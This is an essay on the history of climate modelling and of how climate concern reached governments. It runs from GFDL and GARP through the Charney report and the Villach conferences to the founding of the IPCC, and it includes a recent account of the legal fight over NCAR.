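The US Weather Bureau founded GFDL's forerunner in 1955 under Joseph Smagorinsky, two years before the IGY and twelve before GARP. Its task was to model the atmosphere and, if possible, improve forecasts. Smagorinsky recruited Syukuro Manabe from the University of Tokyo and put him in charge of developing the model. By 1965, according to GFDL, the model had nine levels and used a substantial part of its computing time to calculate radiation, which would matter greatly for the study of carbon dioxide. *1955-65*, a history of the first modelling groups, records that the laboratory moved to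 Princeton in 1968.

Yale Mintz began designing similar experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in the late 1950s. The US Air Force had already paid for research there on the general circulation. Mintz recruited a Japanese meteorologist, Arakawa, and from 1961 they built a series of models. Neither GFDL nor UCLA had enough computing power for everything it wanted. According to the history of climate modelling at easterbrook.ca, GFDL gave up the southern hemisphere, the continents and the mountains to have more layers. UCLA did the opposite, and by 1964 it had a global model with realistic geography but only two layers.

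The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado opened in 1960. The National Science Foundation funds it, and a consortium of universities, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), runs it. NCAR's modelling group dates from 1964, according to Lethal Heating's *timeline history of climate modelling* (2018), a reprint of a Carbon Brief chronology. NCAR had an indirect link to the IGY. Lloyd Berkner, who had proposed the IGY, led the academy committee that recommended a national institute for atmospheric research in 1958. By then Sputnik had made Congress generous towards science, a mood the IGY helped to create, but the committee had started work in 1956 because American meteorology had too few researchers.

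According to the same chronology, the British Met Office had its first general circulation model in 1972, five years after GARP began. But the Met Office was a national weather service with its own staff and budget, and its director, John Mason, had opposed GARP in 1967.

The strongest case for GARP's influence is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. European governments signed its founding convention in 1973, which came into force in 1975, and the centre issued its first regular forecasts in August 1979. Its member states pay in proportion to their national income. They founded it to forecast the weather up to ten days ahead, which no one would have attempted without evidence that such forecasts were possible. GARP's planners had supplied some of that evidence and were organising the observations the centre would need, but the governments wanted better forecasts and to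 share the cost of a large computer. None of the model runs in the Charney report came from the centre.

### What GARP added

GARP gave the existing modelling laboratories reasons to work together, though it founded none itself. In the summer of 1974, while its ships were in the tropical Atlantic, it held a two-week conference near Stockholm on the physical basis of climate and on climate modelling. The conference report included Lorenz's paper on the two kinds of climate prediction. The participants treated the air, oceans, ice, land surface and living things as parts of one climate system. They recommended a range of models, from very simple ones that a scientist could easily understand to full general circulation models. The conference turned GARP's second aim, set out in 1967, into a research plan.

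GARP also had a working group on numerical experimentation, which coordinated tests that the laboratories ran on their own computers. In April 1978 GARP's organising committee brought modelling groups to Washington to compare how well their models reproduced the present climate and how the models responded to changed conditions. W. Lawrence Gates of Oregon State University edited the two volumes of proceedings, and a year later Charney thanked him for his comments on the carbon dioxide study.

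In the 1978 comparison, the groups had run their models with different grids, sea temperatures and treatments of clouds, so when two models disagreed, it was hard to tell why. Around 1990 the working group's successor organised a stricter test, in which about thirty groups simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same sea temperatures. *History of climate modeling* (Edwards, 2011) finds that such comparisons have made modelling more standardised.

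Laboratories did not need an international programme for much of their contact. *Historical Overview* describes how models spread between laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia as scientists took their programs to new jobs or lent them to colleagues. The American Institute of Physics (2010) publishes a family tree of these models and refers to a later study that traced 167 models, from about 1980 to 2022, to 12 families. Related models can share mistakes, so agreement among dozens of them is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent models.

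GARP's largest data set came too late for the first estimates of warming. The Charney group met in July 1979, while the global experiment was still under way. Earlier modellers had checked their results against the ordinary weather network, which the IGY and the World Weather Watch had improved. The best evidence of whether they needed GARP is what they had calculated before it began.

### Manabe and Wetherald's calculations

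Manabe and his GFDL colleague Richard Wetherald published the most important early estimate in May 1967, five months before the WMO and ICSU founded GARP. Their model was a single column of air, from the ground to the stratosphere, that represented the average of the whole Earth, rather than a general circulation model.

In 1956 Plass worked out how carbon dioxide changes the flow of radiation, but he left out the movement of the air. Manabe and Wetherald included it with a simple rule. Whenever the calculated temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height, they assumed that rising air would carry heat upwards until the drop was back to 6.5°C per kilometre. The surface and the air above it therefore warmed together.

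Manabe and Wetherald also allowed for water vapour. Air can hold about 7 per cent more of it for each degree of warming, and they assumed that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, would stay the same. When they doubled carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 ppm, the surface warmed by about 2.4°C. It warmed by only 1.3°C when they kept the actual amount of vapour fixed, so the extra vapour almost doubled the warming. The model's stratosphere cooled as the surface warmed. A brighter Sun would not cool the stratosphere, so later scientists could use this pattern to help identify the cause of the warming.

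A single-column model has no poles, ice or winds. In 1969 Manabe and the oceanographer Kirk Bryan published a model that combined the atmosphere with an ocean, land and sea ice. The model covered only a sixth of the Earth, from the equator to the North Pole across 120° of longitude, according to NOAA's *The First Climate Model*. Manabe and Wetherald modelled a similar area in their 1975 study, the first to double carbon dioxide in a general circulation model. To save computing time, they replaced the ocean with a wet surface that stored no heat, left out the seasons and kept the clouds fixed.

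The surface warmed by about 3°C on average and by much more in the far north. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. In cold regions the air near the ground also mixes little with the air above, so the extra heat stays in a shallow layer. The slice left out Antarctica, where the ice is too thick and cold for this melting to matter much, so it probably exaggerated the effect of ice on the global average.

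These papers did not start out as warnings. Heymann, Achermann and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Science*, distinguish researchers who used climate models to understand the atmosphere, such as Manabe and Mason, from those who used them to predict its future, such as Bolin and NASA's James Hansen. Prediction became a major purpose of modelling only during the 1970s. GFDL could therefore produce the central result with money meant for weather research, but other people had to present it to governments as a forecast.

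### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the predictions of warming. The academy assembled nine scientists under Charney, who met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July. They asked only what would happen to the climate if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level, leaving aside how much fuel people would burn and what warming would do to society.

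Five model runs provided most of the evidence. GFDL had made three and Hansen's group at the Goddard Institute two. Only Manabe and Wetherald's 1975 run was in print. One of the others came from a research proposal and two from private communication.

| Run | Area | Ocean | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL 1 | Slice of the northern hemisphere | Stores no heat | No | No | About 3°C |
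| GFDL 2 | Slice of the northern hemisphere | Stores no heat | No | Yes | About 3°C |
| GFDL 3 | Whole globe | Surface layer | Yes | No | About 2°C |
| Goddard 1 | Whole globe | Surface layer | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C |
| Goddard 2 | Whole globe | Stores no heat | No | Yes | 3.9°C |

The third GFDL run had quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the group halved its result. They acknowledged that this might not be exact, because all the Arctic sea ice in that run had melted in summer. They set aside results from the Met Office because its model held sea temperature and sea ice fixed, which limited how much the surface could warm.

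The group then asked why the models differed. In the tropics, GFDL's runs warmed by slightly more than 1.5°C and Goddard's by 2.5 to 3°C, probably because the models treated tall clouds differently. Goddard's clouds carried too much moisture to great heights, which exaggerated the warming, and GFDL's carried too little. Snow and ice also reached too far towards the equator in the first Goddard run and not far enough in GFDL's first two. Charney and colleagues therefore took 2°C, from GFDL, as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic Goddard run, as an upper bound.

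The group widened these bounds by judgement. They had found no sign that clouds would strongly counteract the warming, so they subtracted only 0.5°C at the bottom. The effect of high clouds was more uncertain, so they added 1°C at the top. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely value. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses" and did not say how likely the true value was to fall outside them. The range has a reputation for being more precise than its derivation justifies, but the group had good reasons to think the warming would not be negligible. Simple models gave similar results, for physical reasons the group could follow step by step.

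Clouds remained one of the weakest parts of the models. GARP had designed its 1974 Atlantic experiment to help with this problem, but five years later the leading laboratories' estimates of tropical warming still differed by almost a factor of two. The group also complained that nobody had observed clouds in enough detail to test the models properly.

Its most awkward finding for governments was that the oceans might delay the warming by several decades without preventing it. Modellers had usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so would absorb heat quickly, but the group thought deeper water might take up much more. By the time people noticed a change, a much larger one might be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

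### How feedbacks turn one degree into three

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and most of it comes from feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. Without feedbacks, by the Charney group's figures, each degree of warming makes the Earth radiate about 4 watts per square metre more, so the surface warms by 4 ÷ 4 = 1°C before the heat balances again. Later calculations put the extra radiation nearer 3.2 watts per square metre per degree, which gives the usual modern figure of about 1.2°C.

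Now suppose that each degree of warming causes changes in water vapour, ice and clouds that add another 0.6°C. The first 1.2°C leads to a further 0.72°C, that leads to 0.43°C, and so on. The additions shrink each time and approach a total of

warming = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 3°C.

The feedback factor of 0.6 is an illustration, chosen to match the best estimate. The Charney group used the same reasoning in a different form. Water vapour halves the extra heat that escapes for each degree of warming, from 4 watts to about 2, which raises the warming from 1 to 2°C. Snow and ice reduce the escaping heat by a further 0.3 watts, to 1.7, which raises the warming to 2.4°C (4 ÷ 1.7). The possible error was 0.8 watts either way, so the warming could be as low as 1.6°C (4 ÷ 2.5) or as high as about 4.5°C (4 ÷ 0.9).

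High values for warming are harder to exclude than low ones because the calculation divides by one minus the feedback factor. If the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the warming falls by 0.6°C, to 2.4°C. If it is 0.7, the warming rises by 1°C, to 4°C. A small mistake about clouds therefore matters more when the other feedbacks are already strong.

### GARP's people among the authors

The nine authors were Charney and Carl Wunsch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Arakawa of UCLA, D. James Baker of the University of Washington, Bolin of Stockholm, Robert Dickinson and Cecil Leith of NCAR, Richard Goody of Harvard and Henry Stommel of Woods Hole. Bolin had chaired GARP's international organising committee, and Charney had chaired the American national panel in its early years. Arakawa had held no comparable post, but the 1966 study of forecast errors had relied on the model he built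 with Mintz. John Perry, who had written about GARP in 1975, headed the report's staff.

This is good evidence that GARP's leaders carried the concern to the White House, but weaker evidence that GARP enabled them to. Bolin had worked with Charney early in his career and had begun studying carbon dioxide in 1957, according to the American Institute of Physics. Baker, Stommel and Wunsch were oceanographers, whose expertise probably mattered most for the warning about delay. An academy looking for authorities on the atmosphere in 1979 would probably have picked Charney even if GARP had never existed, but it might not have thought of Bolin, the only author from outside the United States.

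Manabe and Wetherald would almost certainly have published the 1967 paper without GARP, and probably the 1975 one, since GFDL had its own staff, computer and budget. Modellers would have had fewer chances to compare results, and the Charney group might have found it harder to explain why the models differed. But the group obtained its five runs directly from two American laboratories, which it could have done without GARP.

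### The estimate and the American centre today

A second National Academies panel, under Smagorinsky, re-examined the Charney report in 1982 and kept its range. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC still gave 3°C as the best estimate but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and judged values below 2°C or above 5°C very unlikely. Much of the improvement came from combining models with measured warming and evidence from past climates. Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for about 4.5°C, because they think air pollution has hidden more of the warming than the IPCC assumes. Most estimates are lower, and clouds are still the main reason for the disagreement.

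Charney's group expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year. Fuel use grew more slowly. The July 2026 average at Mauna Loa was nearly halfway between the pre-industrial level the group used, about 290 ppm, and double that level.

In December 2025 the White House announced that it would break up NCAR, where two of the nine authors worked. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called it one of the "largest sources of climate alarmism", as Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported. In January the National Science Foundation asked for comments on handing its supercomputing centre in Wyoming and two research aircraft to other operators, and on redefining the scope of NCAR's research.

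*Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 12 February, a month before the deadline for comments, a foundation official told UCAR that the agency had already decided to transfer the supercomputer. UCAR sued in March. On 1 June Judge Richard Brooke Jackson blocked the transfer for the duration of the case, finding that the foundation had given no reason for it and had probably broken the law. He also thought that a dispute between the administration and the state of Colorado might have played a part. By then 24 employees had left, eight of them from the laboratory that works with the supercomputer.

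The injunction did not cover the rest of the plan. In August a large environmental group filed a second lawsuit, this time against the closure of NCAR itself, and called the decision "politically motivated" (Kusnetz 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). Because the United States funded its modelling centres nationally, it could build them without waiting for an international agreement, but one administration can also try to dismantle a centre without consulting the other countries that use its work.

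## The people and committees that took climate concern to governments

In 1979, the Charney report gave the White House an estimate of future warming. Other governments heard about the risk mainly through UN agencies, in a process that began with a 1971 study outside GARP.

### From Stockholm to the WMO's expert panel

In 1970 a group of scientists spent a month at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewing the most serious environmental problems. All but one lived in the United States, and some felt that global problems needed a more international group. Experts from 14 countries therefore met in Stockholm in 1971 for the Study of Man's Impact on Climate, which private donors and governments funded.

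The American Institute of Physics reports that the participants could not agree whether greenhouse gases were warming the Earth or particles of pollution were cooling it, but they agreed that human activity might change the climate dangerously within a hundred years. They feared, among other things, that melting polar ice would speed up the warming. They recommended research, including more work with computer models and a large international programme to monitor the environment.

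The organisers had planned the study for the UN Conference on the Human Environment, which met in Stockholm the next year, and the study's report was "required reading" for the delegates. The conference led to the creation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which made climate research one of its many concerns. The delegates also heard about many other environmental problems, so climate was probably a minor reason for founding UNEP. GARP had no obvious role in the founding of UNEP, which later paid for most of the assessment behind the 1985 Villach conference.

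The General Assembly's 1974 request came from governments worried about food. The WMO's Secretary-General had noticed how often speakers at international meetings mentioned the effect of climate on harvests. Drought seems to have influenced the request more than anything GARP or Keeling had found. The WMO's Executive Committee then set up the expert panel that reported in 1977. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) reports that Malone, who had helped to start GARP, took part in the panel's work in 1975.

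The panel reaffirmed that scientists expected greenhouse warming, but Zillman writes that it also stressed using existing knowledge better to cope with natural variations. Weather services could follow that advice without taking a view on carbon dioxide. The report mainly affected the WMO, where officials began planning a World Climate Programme and decided to hold a world conference.

### The World Climate Conference of 1979

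The WMO, ICSU and UNEP held a planning workshop in 1978 at Laxenburg, near Vienna, according to ICSU's *The International Council for Science and Climate Change* (2015). The organisers commissioned review papers in advance and chose whom to invite, a method that later conferences copied. Robert White, the former head of the American weather service, chaired the organising committee. In *The World Climate Conference* (1978), White announced that leading experts would present 24 papers in the first week, and about 100 invited experts would draft conclusions for the WMO's Congress in the second. Everyone would attend in a personal capacity, not as a government representative.

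About 350 specialists from 53 countries came to Geneva in February 1979 for the first week of the conference. The International Science Council describes the conference as almost entirely about the physical basis of climate, with little from other disciplines. This seems unfair, because White's programme included farming, fisheries and health, and Zillman lists biologists, doctors, sociologists and economists among the participants.

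The organisers issued a declaration asking nations to use existing knowledge of climate, improve it, and "foresee and prevent" harmful changes caused by people. They called this urgently necessary but were much more guarded about warming. *Declaration of first world climate* (2019), a blog post, quotes a passage on the slow cooling of parts of the northern hemisphere: "whether it will continue or not is unknown". The post concludes that the experts were asking more for research than for urgent action.

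Franz goes further and writes that the conference did not call for action to prevent climate change, although the participants discussed it. That is slightly too strong, because the declaration uses the word "prevent". The participants expected effects to become visible by the end of the century, and thought governments should prepare to redirect parts of the world economy, including energy production, if necessary. But they set no limit on emissions and proposed no treaty.

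The WMO's Executive Committee had asked them whether ministers should meet to discuss climate. At the Congress in spring 1979, the heads of weather services considered a ministerial conference and decided it would be premature.

### Delegates who ran weather services

Climate scientists in the 1970s rarely had access to policy-makers at home. The officials they knew were mostly junior and had little influence on their own governments. Scientists and sympathetic officials often had a better chance of influencing an international body, whose decisions they could then quote at home.

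White was well placed to do this because he represented the United States at the WMO while he ran the Weather Bureau and later NOAA. He used American commitments to influence the WMO, and the WMO's decisions to influence the American government. He could also support a recommendation for a climate programme by offering staff, instruments and part of a budget, which an academic scientist could not do.

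This helps explain why the WMO acted so quickly. The conference ended on 23 February, and the Congress founded the World Climate Programme at its meeting in April and May, with separate branches for data, applications, research and the effects of climate on society. Many delegates could start work on the first three with people they already employed. They also stood to gain money and responsibilities from the programme, which made them receptive to it.

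However, the delegates had no authority over energy policy, so raising climate concern through the WMO led more easily to research than to limits on emissions.

### GARP's committee and its successor

The research branch of the new programme was briefly called the Climate Change and Variability Research Programme before it became the World Climate Research Programme. The WMO and ICSU sponsored it jointly, under an agreement that followed directly from the one for GARP. It took over GARP's organisation, including administrative support from the WMO, a small staff of its own and an independent committee of scientists. A Joint Scientific Committee replaced GARP's Joint Organizing Committee, with much the same task.

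Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin*, a short biography, dates the change to 1980. The two programmes overlapped because GARP formally continued until 1982 while scientists worked on the data from its global experiment. Like its predecessor, the new committee planned large international projects. An early one collected cloud measurements from several countries' weather satellites, which helped fill a gap that Charney's group had pointed out in 1979.

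This body inherited more from GARP than any other, but its task was to plan research, and the warning reached governments mainly through other channels. The WMO's Congress had invited UNEP to lead the branch that studied the effects of climate on society. UNEP, the WMO and ICSU then held a series of joint meetings in Villach, Austria, under the World Climate Programme as a whole. The research programme remained mostly meteorological. Scientists who wanted to study climate together with chemistry and biology found it too narrow, and in 1986 ICSU started a separate programme for them.

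### From caution to a treaty proposal at Villach

Bolin chaired the first Villach meeting, in October 1980. Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who took part, remembered it as the point when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". The participants told the three agencies that serious effects were likely enough to require international research, but that it was too early to plan how to manage carbon dioxide. Few outsiders saw their conclusions. On the train home, Bolin and other participants agreed that they needed a broader and more international assessment.

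Scientists were used to keeping out of policy. ICSU founded a Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) in 1969 to collect and review environmental research. When journalists asked a leader of one of its studies what governments should do, he answered that they should read the report, and then, when asked what they should do next, that they should read it again.

The assessment Bolin wanted began in Stockholm in 1982, under SCOPE's name. UNEP provided most of the money, and the WMO, ICSU, a Swedish energy research board and an American environmental institute gave smaller amounts. The four main editors were Bolin, Döös, Richard Warrick and Jill Jäger. Their text was the scientific basis for a second large conference at Villach, held from 9 to 15 October 1985 according to *Villach Konferenz*, the online chronicle of the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt).

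The conference brought together 89 scientists from 29 countries and the sponsoring organisations. James Bruce, a senior official in Canada's weather service, chaired it, although the International Science Council names Bolin, who had chaired the 1980 meeting. UNEP and the WMO mostly chose scientists who worked for governments or under contract to them, while ICSU mostly chose academics. The organisers asked all the scientists to set aside their countries' policies.

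Their main finding was that gases other than carbon dioxide could bring warming sooner. Methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans also trap infrared radiation, and their concentrations were rising. The SCOPE editors expected the carbon dioxide concentration to double between about 2050 and 2100. With the other gases included, the warming effect could equal that of a doubling as early as 2030.

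A rough calculation shows why the date moved so much. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so

share of a doubling's effect = log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration).

In 1983 scientists at an interim Villach meeting projected about 440 ppm of carbon dioxide by 2025, which is about 12 ppm higher than the July 2025 average at Mauna Loa. If the pre-industrial level was 275 ppm, which is within the range they accepted, the projected level is 1.6 times as high. The base-2 logarithm of 1.6 is 0.68, so carbon dioxide alone would have about two thirds of the effect of a doubling. If the other gases added half as much again, the total would be 0.68 × 1.5 = 1.02, a full doubling.

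Accounts differ on how much the other gases mattered. The SCOPE editors put their effect at about half that of carbon dioxide, the conference called them almost as important, and Bolin later wrote that they had proved equally important. Even the lowest estimate is enough to bring the date forward to about 2030.

### Old science and new advice

Franz compares the Villach findings with earlier assessments and finds little new science in them. The conference expected 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same range as the Charney report. The SCOPE editors had allowed for up to 5.5°C, and they expected carbon dioxide to rise more slowly than earlier groups had. Specialists already knew about the other greenhouse gases. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council had discussed them and still recommended further research before any limits on fuel use.

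The advice was much bolder. The Villach participants told governments that past climate was no longer a safe guide for planning dams, farms and coastal defences, and that policies on energy and fossil fuels could strongly affect how fast the Earth warmed. They also asked UNEP, the WMO and ICSU to consider a global treaty if they thought one necessary. Participants from the US Department of Energy wanted a weaker statement, but witnesses disagree about how openly they objected at Villach.

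The advice was probably bolder partly because the scientists did not have to answer to their governments. But the same three agencies had sponsored the 1980 meeting, which reached much more cautious conclusions. The participants had also changed. Many were engineers or biologists from government departments who had not worked on climate before and were surprised by how soon it might change. Jäger recalled that the new date made warming a problem for the generation already alive.

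Climate scientists had spent years trying to interest officials in the next century, but some participants had also heard from officials who wanted practical advice on current decisions. An official from the province of Alberta asked Bruce whether the government was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms after a drought. If the region was going to stay dry, the rescues might only delay the farmers' losses.

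The greatest encouragement may have been the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which governments adopted in March 1985. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who led UNEP, had pressed for that agreement and wanted one on climate next. The two subjects overlapped because CFCs both damage the ozone layer and trap heat. UNEP treated ozone loss and climate change together in its plans for a June 1985 conference in Washington with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Environmental officials could therefore learn about the other gases through their work on ozone, rather than through GARP or its successor.

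The WMO published the Villach conclusions in a 78-page report, *Report of the International conference of the Assessment of the role of carbon dioxide* (1986), and its catalogue entry for the report recommends them to "national decision makers". But Bruce remembered that the WMO and UNEP used the report mainly among themselves, and Franz finds that the conference's leaders made no effort to distribute it widely. The IPCC later wrote that its sponsors' joint work had "reached a decision stage" at Villach. That phrase fits what the agencies decided to do next better than it fits how much attention governments were paying in 1985.

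### Careers that crossed from weather to climate

Several people who worked on the weather programmes later helped bring climate concern to officials. Gates, for example, who had edited the results of GARP's 1978 comparison of models, gave the paper on the physical basis of climate at the 1979 conference (*Proceedings of the World Climate Conference*).

| Person | Post or role in weather and its research | Part in bringing climate to officials | Sources |
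|---|---|---|---|
| Bert Bolin | First chairman of ICSU's atmospheric committee (1964) and of GARP's organising committee | Chaired Villach in 1980, edited the assessment for Villach in 1985, chaired the IPCC from 1988 to 1997 | Stockholm University; International Science Council; Franz |
| Bo Döös | Director of GARP's planning staff | Edited the assessment for Villach in 1985 | Boletín OMM; Franz |
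| Thomas Malone | Secretary of the committee that planned GARP | Took part in the WMO's climate panel in 1975, called for a treaty at Villach in 1985 | Heymann; Franz |
| Robert White | Head of the US Weather Bureau, then of NOAA; a founder of the World Weather Watch | Represented the United States at the WMO, chaired the 1979 conference | American Institute of Physics; Zillman |
| Joseph Smagorinsky | Head of the laboratory that became GFDL, from 1955 | Led the 1982 review of the Charney report | GFDL; National Academies |
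| Yuri Izrael | Acting First Vice-President of the WMO in 1979 | Joined the platform at the opening of the 1979 conference | Zillman |
| W. Lawrence Gates | Editor of GARP's 1978 comparison of models | Gave a review paper at the 1979 conference | *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* |

The careers of Bolin and Döös are the strongest evidence of GARP's influence. Bolin had run its scientific committee and Döös its planning staff, and they were two of the four main editors of the text on which the Villach conference relied. The case for White's influence rests more on the World Weather Watch and his government posts than on GARP. Izrael's presence on the platform shows that the WMO's leaders backed the conference, but not that he took the warning to Moscow.

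These overlaps would be stronger evidence of GARP's influence if the field had been larger. Scientists worldwide published only about 75 papers on climate change in 1975. With so few specialists, the same people would probably have sat on many of the committees even without GARP.

Malone's career is the most useful test, because he changed his mind long after he helped plan GARP. In 1984 he told the US Congress that the National Research Council's 1983 report called for "caution not panic". (Franz describes Malone as chairman of that report, but the physicist William Nierenberg led the committee that wrote it.) About a year later, at Villach, Malone said it was time to start the "long, tedious and sensitive task" of drafting a treaty on greenhouse gases, climate and energy.

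Malone's experience of GARP was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the change. He called the finding about other gases the most important development, and a surprise. But the report he had defended in Congress already covered those gases. It had also argued that governments usually need decades to make even modest progress on such problems, and listed the ozone layer as an example. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer weakened that argument, and Malone mentioned the agreement in his remarks. Franz therefore thinks the new science was only part of the reason for Malone's change, which seems right.

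### Researchers from outside GARP

Much of the Villach case came from fields that GARP had hardly touched. To estimate future carbon dioxide, the SCOPE editors needed to know how much fuel people would burn and how much carbon forests and oceans would absorb. SCOPE had promoted the first extensive studies of how carbon moves through air, water, soil and living things, work that GARP's forecasters had little use for.

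Energy researchers held their own meetings. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre at Laxenburg with members from East and West, published the papers from one of them as *Carbon dioxide, climate and society* (1978). Jill Williams, who edited the volume, came to the subject through energy research. Later, as Jill Jäger, she helped to edit the SCOPE assessment and organised much of the work that followed Villach.

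Ecologists joined at the interim meeting of 1983. Biologists explained which changes in climate mattered most to crops and ecosystems, and modellers said which of these they could calculate. An average warming of 3°C means little to a farmer, who needs to know about rainfall and frost in the growing season. The advisory group that UNEP, the WMO and ICSU set up in 1986 also mixed disciplines. *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU* (Potter, 1986) lists seven members, including Bolin, the modeller Syukuro Manabe and Gordon Goodman, who directed an energy and environment institute in Stockholm.

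At least three of the 89 people at Villach had worked on GARP. Franz names eight people who chaired the conference or were main editors of the SCOPE assessment, and at least two of them, Bolin and Döös, had helped to run GARP. The third is Malone, who gave concluding remarks. These names cannot be used to estimate a percentage, because organisers are not a fair sample of the participants. The total also depends on how broadly involvement is defined. Nearly every national weather service had contributed to GARP's global experiment, so almost any government meteorologist at Villach could have claimed some connection.

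Without GARP, UNEP would still have had its own reasons to pay for an assessment, and specialists in carbon, energy and ecology could have written much of it. Bolin's long work on carbon dioxide would still have made him a candidate to lead it. But the assessment also needed a leader whom scientists in rival countries and different fields would trust, and Bolin had gained much of his experience of bringing such people together while planning and running GARP.

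## Why governments responded: rival explanations

At Villach in 1985, scientists asked the agencies that had invited them to set up a small task force and to consider a treaty if they thought it necessary. By the end of 1988, governments had no treaty but had created the IPCC to assess the science under their own supervision. Scholars explain this in several ways, and some of their explanations seem to conflict only because they answer different questions. Noticing a risk, creating a body to assess it and changing energy policy are separate steps, and officials may take one without taking the next.

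### From the advisory group to the IPCC

UNEP, the WMO and ICSU set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) counts six members, two from each sponsor, although the announcement at the time listed seven. Bolin, a member, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It had no duty to report to governments, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared the members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

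Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in autumn 1987, one at Villach and one at Bellagio in Italy. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, a rate they based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate. They estimated that this could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two thirds.

Governments had already started on another route in May 1987, when delegates at the WMO's Congress accepted Villach's call for regular assessments but wanted governments to guide them. In early June the WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to carry out the assessments, and UNEP's governing body soon agreed. In March 1988 the WMO's Secretary-General wrote to ask member governments whether they wanted to join a new panel.

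The Toronto conference of June 1988 grew out of an offer that Canada's environment minister had made two years earlier. Its 341 participants called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. The largest cut discussed at Bellagio was more than three times as large. Participants disagree about where the 20 per cent figure came from. Some say environmental groups pushed it through. Others credit the working group on energy, which calculated that better efficiency could provide half of the cut and cleaner energy the other half. Franz thinks both probably played a part.

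The IPCC held its first session in Geneva that November. All members of the WMO and UNEP could attend, but Hughes reports in *Governments* that only 30 countries sent delegates. They elected Bolin chairman and formed three working groups, led by Britain on science, the Soviet Union on impacts and the United States on possible responses.

### An epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas argues that experts can change what governments want. When a problem is complex and uncertain, officials may not know what is in their country's interest, so they turn to specialists, who explain what is at stake and suggest policies. Haas had earlier used this idea to explain a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, where scientists who agreed about the pollution had access to senior officials.

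In 1992 Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging evidence;
- a common policy aim.

Matthew Paterson, another political scientist, concluded in 1996 that this was a plausible account of how climate became an international political issue. He saw the IPCC as the epistemic community "at its most organised".

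Climate scientists of the 1980s shared beliefs about causes. They had agreed on roughly the same range of warming since 1979, and James Bruce, who chaired the 1985 conference, remembered very little dissent about the science. Most also shared standards of evidence, although some Soviet scientists, led by Mikhail Budyko, relied more on traces of past warm periods than on computer models.

They were much less united in their values. Budyko expected greenhouse warming but thought it would benefit farming and the economy. At several meetings he said that cutting emissions "would be a crime against humanity". American experts were divided too. In 1983 the National Research Council and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each published a report on greenhouse warming. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* compares the council's report to a flashing yellow light and the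 EPA's to a flashing red one.

A common policy aim is the hardest of the four to find. The scientists who met at Villach in 1980 thought it too early to plan any control of carbon dioxide, and those who met there in 1985 asked only that their sponsors consider a treaty. A smaller group set the target of 0.1°C. About 50 people attended the 1987 workshop at Villach, and the steering committee and 14 others attended the one at Bellagio. Bolin belonged to both the steering committee and the advisory group but described himself as "very ambivalent" about the latter's work.

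Haas's term therefore fits a few dozen activists between 1985 and 1988 better than climate scientists in general. These activists did carry the concern to governments. Several of their colleagues say Goodman drafted the climate passages in the 1987 report of the World Commission on Environment and Development. When the commission presented its report to the UN General Assembly, a speech by the Maldives' delegate helped draw attention to climate change.

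But Haas's theory also predicts that experts will help governments work out their interests, and in Washington this hardly happened. The Department of Energy and the EPA had access to the same research but drew opposite conclusions, each largely in line with its own responsibilities. The idea of an epistemic community better explains how some officials came to hear the warning than what they did about it.

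### Ozone and the opportunity of 1985

Franz also doubts that agreement among scientists was decisive, because the science at Villach was mostly old. A second common explanation is that the conference redefined the problem to include other gases besides carbon dioxide. But this had little effect on the later debate, which soon returned to carbon dioxide and fuel. Ranchers and rice farmers, for example, did not organise to defend themselves, even though cattle and rice fields give off methane.

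Franz gives more weight to the conference's international character and to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The findings then reached governments partly by accident. US Department of Energy officials complained so loudly about the conference when they got home that they drew more attention to it there.

West Germany responded faster than the United States, but Villach was probably not the main reason. The German Physical Society warned of a "climate catastrophe" in a report dated November 1985, and newspapers illustrated the story with Cologne Cathedral standing in the North Sea. A commission of the West German parliament later recommended preventive action. One German climatologist who had been at Villach joined the discussions at home. But the society had studied the subject since the early 1980s and published its report only a month after the conference, so it had probably done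 most of the work beforehand.

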